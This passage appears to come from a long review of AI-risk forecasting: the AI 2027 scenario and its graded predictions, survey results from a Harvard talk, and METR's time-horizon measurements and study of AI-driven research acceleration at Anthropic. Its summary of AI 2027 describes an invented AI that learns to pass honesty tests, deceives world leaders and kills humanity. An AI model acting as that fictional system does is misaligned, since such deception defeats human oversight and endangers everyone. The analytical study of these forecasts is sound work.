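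The historical claim is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several deaths, but these were fears of local harm. In 2008 a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe and could explain why, whereas AI researchers have reached no such agreement about superintelligence.

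Roose's charge is harder to dismiss, but it needs an example of a warning that failed. Neither the pause letter nor the 2023 sentence predicts that any existing model would cause a catastrophe, or gives a date for one. Asking companies to pause before the next model is a precaution, which doesn't require predicting a catastrophe. Hinton said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Roose's charge does apply to some activists, who have treated fairly weak models as possible causes of extinction.

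How much a safe release should reassure anyone depends on what the warning was. If each new model carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of five safe releases in a row. Someone who initially thought that level of risk and no danger at all equally likely should, after five safe releases, give the 10 per cent claim about a 37 per cent chance of being true. If the warning was only about machines far more capable than today's, the safe releases are no evidence against it.

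The drawback of this defence is that someone whose warning can never be proved wrong can't build a record of being right either. People who have heard the warning for twenty years have some reason to ask what they would expect to see if it were false.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after and published the results together, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

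About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They had chosen to attend an evening event with an alarming title, and most already knew the arguments fairly well. The survey used AI Impacts' question about extinction but added the condition that companies went "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates.

Participants chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

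| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as expected, since the others had heard the case before. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to support any explanation, including Kestin and Soares's suggestion that experts may have been more receptive to the objections raised in the conversation.

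The result is more encouraging for persuasion than that of Field's experiment, in which five minutes of reading had no detectable effect on AI researchers. It is still weak evidence. There was no comparison group, people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and nobody asked them again a month later. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who left early or skipped the second may have been less impressed. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, but an hour with one advocate and a moderator can raise confidence without making answers more accurate.

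The survey also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. After the hour-long talk by a co-author of the book, 96 per cent agreed with it, up from 93 per cent before, but only 65 per cent put the risk of extinction at 40 per cent or more. At least three in ten of the audience therefore agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but thought extinction much less likely than the book claims.

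## AI 2027, a dated scenario and its grading

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a story that dated almost every step towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing later, gave no date for it. AI 2027's dates helped it reach politicians and let anyone check it against events.

### A forecast from 2021

People took AI 2027 seriously mainly because of *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario Kokotajlo had posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each following year through 2026 as if the previous ones had happened. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his account, and said that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should first produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

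Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post with him.

| What the story has | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models reach better answers by writing "notes to self" | Right; researchers call this chain of thought |
| Training runs cost over $100 million, and revenue covers the cost by 2023 | Right |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
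| Models stop growing much in 2024, and the chip shortage eases | Some bigger models appeared, and the shortage got worse |
| Good AI agents arrive in 2025, after training on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival political camps by 2026 | Wrong, as Kokotajlo mostly concedes |
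| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Too low; Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions |

This is an impressive list for 2021, when few people expected any of it. But Kokotajlo attached no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the post. He was also one of its two graders, and he says he was lucky with the exact years. People also look back at the forecasts that did well, which creates a selection effect. *2025 in AI predictions* found several other bold forecasts for 2025 false or mostly false, including a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

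The 2021 post's successes mostly concern how language models would develop, while its worst misses concern chip factories and politics. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had underestimated how many people would use AI. His answer is fair for adoption but doesn't address factories or governments, which matter a great deal in AI 2027. He thinks his record should raise people's confidence in that scenario by an amount that is "not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 contains more technological leaps than the 2021 post did, and the last of them is unprecedented.

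### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then teamed up with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean joined them, and Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more readable.

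*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company called OpenBrain, which wants to automate its own research to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. Its AI agents write more and more of its software, and by the end of 2026 have nearly doubled the speed of its research on AI methods. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a system that codes better than the best engineers. AI systems then take over the rest of the research, each generation helps to build a better one, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of the year.

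The company's alignment team trains each system to be honest but cannot tell whether it is honest or has only learned what the tests can detect. In one ending, the AI deceives the world's leaders and kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. The story therefore combines claims about pace, risk and alignment, which people tend to conflate, and a reader who enjoys the plot can easily accept or reject all three together.

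The dates came from two models. The first extended the trend in AI's time horizon to estimate when it would be long enough for coding to be automated. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The second model estimated how much faster research would go after coding was automated.

When AI 2027 was published, none of its writers thought that 2027 was more likely than not. Lifland says in AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and his colleagues' were later. Alexander explained this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th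 percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the year by which an event will probably have happened. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 11 per cent in 2029 and less in each later year, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it has happened reaches 50 per cent only at the end of 2029.

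The project's website did not add a note explaining this distinction until November 2025. By then most people knew the forecast from its title, and El Louadi soon described it as an assertion of near-certain doom. Readers are not wholly to blame for that, because the group should have expected people to remember the year when it named the forecast after it and told a story in which that year's events happen.

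### Fiction, curves and slow diffusion

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction" in a response he quotes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. A vivid story can make a chain of events feel probable, even though each added event makes the whole chain less likely. Marcus wanted evidence that the technology could do what the scenario required, and he thought forecasts of AGI in two or three years did not "pass the sniff test".

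Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is far less likely to come true than a single claim. He told Collier that writing a scenario complements ordinary forecasting, because a forecaster who has to fill in each step may find a gap in the plot or realize that something he had dismissed makes sense. That is a good reason to write scenarios but a weaker reason for others to believe them, since readers don't see the plots that the writers abandoned.

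The most detailed criticism of the models, which were meant to contain the evidence for the scenario, came from a blogger who writes as titotal. He concentrated on an assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon would be than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The times are then 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1). The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The choice of this curve largely determines the forecast date, and the data on current systems affect it much less than they seem to.

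One argument for such a curve is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the longest doublings may need few new skills. But a short run of data cannot show whether the trend will bend that way. By August 2026 Kokotajlo's group largely agreed. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the reliance on time horizons "serviceable" but says it has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, and it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding.

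Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*, and it became the best-known alternative. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little gain when owners first swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need time to learn where a system fails. Self-driving cars, for example, worked on most roads long before anyone could safely remove the driver.

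This is a strong argument against expecting AI to transform hospitals or courts in a year. It applies less directly to *AI 2027*, where the decisive steps take place inside one company that builds the tools, knows them well and can use them the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to claim that research itself has speed limits, because researchers have to wait for experiments and for lessons from real use. Kokotajlo's group disputes this in its reply to their essay, but its own models incorporate part of it. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI doubles the speed of coding, the whole project goes only a third faster. Much of the dispute depends on how far AI can speed up the other half, and data on public adoption of AI will not settle that.

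### GPT-5 and the White House

US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 that May in an interview about the AI race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian.

Opinion turned in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a botched and overhyped launch of models that were nonetheless among the best available, and worries that officials in Washington would conclude that progress had stalled. The computer scientist Cal Newport caught the mood in the title of his essay, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

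David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that fears of runaway superintelligence and mass unemployment were misguided (Fortune, 2025). His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an extract by the journalist who wrote about the dispute for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes Krishnan and notes that neither man answered requests for comment.

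GPT-5 could not have proved *AI 2027* wrong, because nothing decisive in the scenario happens before 2027. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* compares Krishnan to someone who hears a warning about Covid in November 2019 and calls it a false alarm in February because nobody he knows has caught it. GPT-5's disappointing performance was fair evidence that progress might be slower than in the scenario. But AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad only weeks earlier, years before most forecasters expected, and an official who ignored that result was using evidence selectively.

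### Later dates, reported as a retreat

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said he now expected events somewhat later than the scenario described. Marcus said the scenario had "officially been postponed" and complained that people had built their world around a fantasy. He reported that Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

A month later AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old models and forecast fully automated coding about three to five years later than they had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before then. Newspapers reported that the experts had delayed doomsday. Antena 3, following The Guardian, compared 2027 with forecasts of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

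The group objected to news coverage of its revised forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the post, The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Independent had compared the old most-likely year with the new median. Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's own date had moved by a year or two.

The newspapers exaggerated the change but got its direction right. The forecast from the group's model had shifted by several years, and the group wrote that its timelines had lengthened over 2025. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but they still lose some credibility when many of the people who heard the original forecast never knew how uncertain it was.

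### Sixty-five per cent of the pace

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from 72% | 74.5% |
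| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| Length of coding task completed at 80% success | 1.04 of the predicted pace, or 0.66 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Well behind |

The group reported two values for the task-length result because a graph it had shared publicly in 2025 contained an error. Progress kept pace with the model's actual forecast but fell well short of the curve on that graph.

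The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The group preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and this gave the lowest result. The speed-up of research matters most to the plot and scored worst, at 17 per cent. A member of the group explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, so the score is a poor measure of the rate of improvement since. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that in April 2025 the group had misjudged the quantity on which the whole explosion depends.

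Most of the descriptive predictions held up too. As predicted, personal assistants struggled to find users while coding agents quickly became popular. The group admitted that some of these predictions were easy and that others were already true at publication. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months.

In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the rest of the scenario holds, which the 2025 results cannot test, it placed the explosion about two years too early, though in roughly the right decade.

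### The dates come back

During 2026, progress caught up with the scenario. Revenue moved further ahead of the prediction, and the value of the leading companies roughly matched it again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Another was that he had estimated full automation would require AI to handle tasks that would take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year after using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

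On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo wrote, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all."

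| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work on *AI 2027* | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | End of 2028 |
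| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given such an acceleration less than a 4 per cent chance. Such a surprising result can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Someone who fully trusted the model, but thought METR had a one in ten chance of reporting an acceleration this large by mistake, should have concluded from the report that the acceleration was only about 29 per cent likely to be real (0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1)). Lifland and colleagues had grounds for trusting their model less than that, including figures from Anthropic that also suggested an acceleration. But one of their new forecasts discards every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate. In the few that remain, the superhuman researcher arrives around February 2027, a date that is only as reliable as that estimate.

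Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

The technology writer Ramez Naam cites contrary evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had published nothing comparable. METR, however, measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so AI could be improving twice as fast on such tests while remaining much less useful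 for messy work. Whether progress on tests or usefulness for messy work matters more for an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI research resembles a well-specified test.

Even sympathetic readers thought the group's forecast was too aggressive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi called a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a serious possibility, but less than 50 per cent likely. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been announcing for months.

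### Did the forecasts feed the race?

Some critics think such warnings are harmful as well as mistaken. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that the warnings' biggest effect has been to make AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Warnings could plausibly have this effect, because if people believe AI will soon decide who rules the world, investors will want a share of it and governments will want to build it first.

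The history of the companies offers some support. Kokotajlo himself says that Shane Legg founded DeepMind because he predicted AGI by the late 2020s. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. People like these set out to build powerful AI partly because they believed it was coming and feared who else might build it.

The charge is much weaker against *AI 2027*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years before it came out, and they had far better access to investors than Kokotajlo did. President Trump signed his order on American leadership in AI ten weeks before publication. Vance's apparent reference does show that a politician could be interested in the story and still draw a conclusion about competing with China, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted governments to slow down.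 But Sacks and Krishnan favoured a fast-moving industry while denying that AGI was near, so officials evidently did not need to believe the forecast to support the race.

Nobody can observe how the industry would have grown if people worried about AI had kept quiet. Even if their warnings did speed it up, that would be a reason to choose their words and audiences carefully, but it would not make the forecasts less accurate. Governments also cannot prepare for what the forecasts describe if they never hear an accurate warning.

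### What a missed date would refute

In *AI #194*, also from November 2026, Zvi predicts that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will say every warning about AI has been discredited. He thinks forecasters should then lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were almost certain Clinton would win. Anyone who stated 2027 as a fact should lose more than that, and the loss for someone who gave a probability can be calculated.

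Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the economist Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Either outcome would be evidence about whose view is better, but not decisive evidence. If Kokotajlo means 60 per cent, someone who began undecided between them should become 67 per cent confident in Erdil if the explosion does not happen, because that outcome was twice as likely on his view (0.8 against 0.4). If it does happen, the same person should become 75 per cent confident in Kokotajlo.

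If 2027 passes without full automation of coding and research, that would be evidence against extending the recent trend in those fields to full automation within a year. It would be little evidence about whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. Refuting that claim would require companies to automate their research and then find that progress hardly accelerated. The absence of automation in 2027 also wouldn't test the alignment claim, just as the founders' missed dates didn't.

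But a group that revises its forecast every quarter can always point to the latest version, and then no forecast ever counts as a failure. Each statement should be scored as it stood when it was made. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast of an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 should stay on his record whatever he has written since. At least one sceptic has accepted the same terms, because he thought that gloating would not count unless he had committed himself in public. His *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". He and Kokotajlo will have to agree on a definition of "meaningfully" before anyone can grade that prediction.

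## METR's measurements as a substitute for opinion

Kokotajlo's group took much of its evidence from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. METR tries to measure what AI systems can do, rather than relying on somebody's judgement as surveys and scenarios do, so that people who disagree about the future can at least start from the same numbers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

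Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because early systems fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Nobody can then compare scores on the old test with scores on its harder replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR solved this problem by using the time people take to do a task as a common scale. METR combined three sets of tasks, including one of 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds and one of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

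METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then has an AI system attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. It is easiest to describe using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. On this curve, the log-odds fall by a fixed amount, *b*, each time the task doubles in length. For a system with horizon *h* and a task of length *t*, the log-odds of success are *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*).

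Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23 per cent. The system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that are 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes.

| Length of task for a person | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
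|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | +1.39 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | +0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

### Why worried and sceptical readers cite the same graph

METR plotted the horizons of systems released over six years and first estimated that the horizons doubled about every seven months. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or four years and four months at that rate. Many readers therefore took the graph as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts objected that the graph had little bearing on AGI, "except to provide evidence against the most aggressive forecasts".

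Worried readers look at the slope of the trend, because anything that doubles every few months soon becomes very large. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points out that the trend is still exponential at an 80 per cent success rate, though the time horizons are shorter. Sceptics look at how short the horizons are and how often a system fails on tasks that a person would finish in a morning.

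The same METR result can be used to support opposing views of AI progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that system's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, then a record, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models. These figures imply that the log-odds of success fell by only about 0.4 with each doubling of task length, so the system solved some surprisingly long tasks while still failing many short ones. Quoting only one of the horizons gives an incomplete account of what METR measured.

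METR also gave sceptics a reason to trust it by publishing a result that enthusiasts disliked. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) let experienced open-source developers use AI tools on some tasks in their own projects. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. METR called this a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, so it is a poor guide to the effects of the much better tools of late 2026. But it is still good evidence that people cannot reliably judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

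### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

As AI systems improve, their horizons depend more on the longest tasks, of which METR has few. The Decoder counted only 14 samples for Opus 4.5, presumably among the longer tasks, since the shortest set alone had 66. Suppose a system solves 7 of 14 tasks that each take a person four hours. Its success rate is probably between 23 and 77 per cent. With the slope from the example above, each of those rates is two doublings from the midpoint, so the horizon could be anywhere from 1 to 16 hours. METR put the upper limit for Opus 4.5 at over 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data.

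The uncertainty grew with the next model. Joel Becker, a member of METR's technical staff, said "we're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The graph is therefore least informative about the strongest systems, which are the ones people argue about. The shortage of difficult tasks is hardly METR's fault, since timing an expert on even one task that takes several weeks is expensive.

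Critics also object to the 50 per cent success threshold, because few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. How much this matters depends on how hard the work is to check. A programmer who can see at once whether code works can discard the failures, but half-right legal advice may take more work to check than to write.

Naam makes the more serious criticism that researchers tend to choose tidy tasks because they need ones a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is full of unclear instructions and unstated requirements. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's graph are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

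Some of that gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while someone who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, a gap of three or four times would remain. Naam also had to infer the newest systems' horizons from their general test scores, because METR had not measured them. His comparison is strong evidence that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about the exact size of the discrepancy.

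Extrapolation adds a further uncertainty, because METR can measure the recent rate of growth but not whether it will continue. If horizons double every four months instead of every seven, they will grow from one hour to a working month in about two and a half years rather than more than four.

### Staff estimates and METR's study of Anthropic

An intelligence explosion would begin inside an AI company, where outsiders can't run tests. Much of the public evidence about Anthropic therefore came from asking its employees. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that in February 2026 the median researcher there said that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. For the later Mythos Preview, the average answer was fourfold. Todd doubted the size of these gains because of METR's trial with the developers. By October, staff who used the best internal model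 reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If an answer of 12 is accurate, but the work the staff had in mind is half of what it takes to improve a model, the company would improve its models only about 1.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that speeding up engineering by 1.6 times would speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, since progress also depends on other research work, computing power and data.

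METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's answers. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks from automated research and judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

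From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated that possibility at Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks there. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal analyses, and records of computing power and staff numbers. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to a doubling of the pace on well-specified tasks.

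METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that someone who saw only the public models could instead defend the view that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

Measuring the acceleration was easier than explaining it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right if Anthropic spent the extra money on staff, experiments or data. In that case, METR may have attributed too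 much of the acceleration to AI.

METR listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, includes two reasons the acceleration might look too large. The index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index had also sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this finding.

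METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves, and they had not expected a marked acceleration, because research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. This makes it less likely that they found an acceleration because they were looking for one. But the data could still contain errors, and the people who supplied it could still have persuaded them.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

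Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered to those conclusions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

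McCandlish's reason is plausible, because a list of the techniques that doubled a company's progress would be useful to its rivals. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide the list even if it posed no danger, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

In spring, a few months earlier, Anthropic had asked readers to trust the opposite claim. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that AI had contributed little to the advances behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic based this mainly on interviews with the people involved, which it called the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Readers could not check this claim or the autumn claim that AI had helped a great deal.

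METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Its method began as a way to replace expert judgement, but most readers again have to decide whether to trust a few experts on METR's most important claim. METR's researchers had at least seen the evidence, unlike most people in the dispute. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", while others shortened their timelines after reading it. Many of them had not done so when the companies announced much the same thing, which suggests that METR's reputation strongly influenced them.

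### METR's independence

The people who believed METR over the companies were relying partly on its independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR therefore depends on Anthropic for access, though not for money, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back.

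Mother Jones describes other connections. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the study, and the co-author declined. METR disclosed this and said that its updated policy would require anyone in that position to leave the project. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR had conceded in May that some of its people were socially close to staff at the AI companies. Apart from the November study, Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff similar access to its premises and researchers to what its own employees have.

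A METR staff member told Mother Jones that the organisation thinks it "extremely important" to minimise pressure from such connections. He said METR therefore takes no money from the companies and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

METR's record supports that answer to some extent. It published the trial that found AI slowed developers down, and told Anthropic in May that its risk report was inadequate. The disclosures also let readers judge the conflicts. But social ties can influence which explanations seem reasonable to a researcher without anyone applying pressure, and a disclosure does not correct for that. Anthropic compares outside evaluators to bank examiners, who have the legal power to demand a bank's records. But METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

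It is hard to say which way an evaluator eager to please Anthropic would have leaned. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may like to hear that its progress has doubled, but the same finding could also bring stricter regulation.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

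On 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, its own account of how AI was changing its research. It reports that agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

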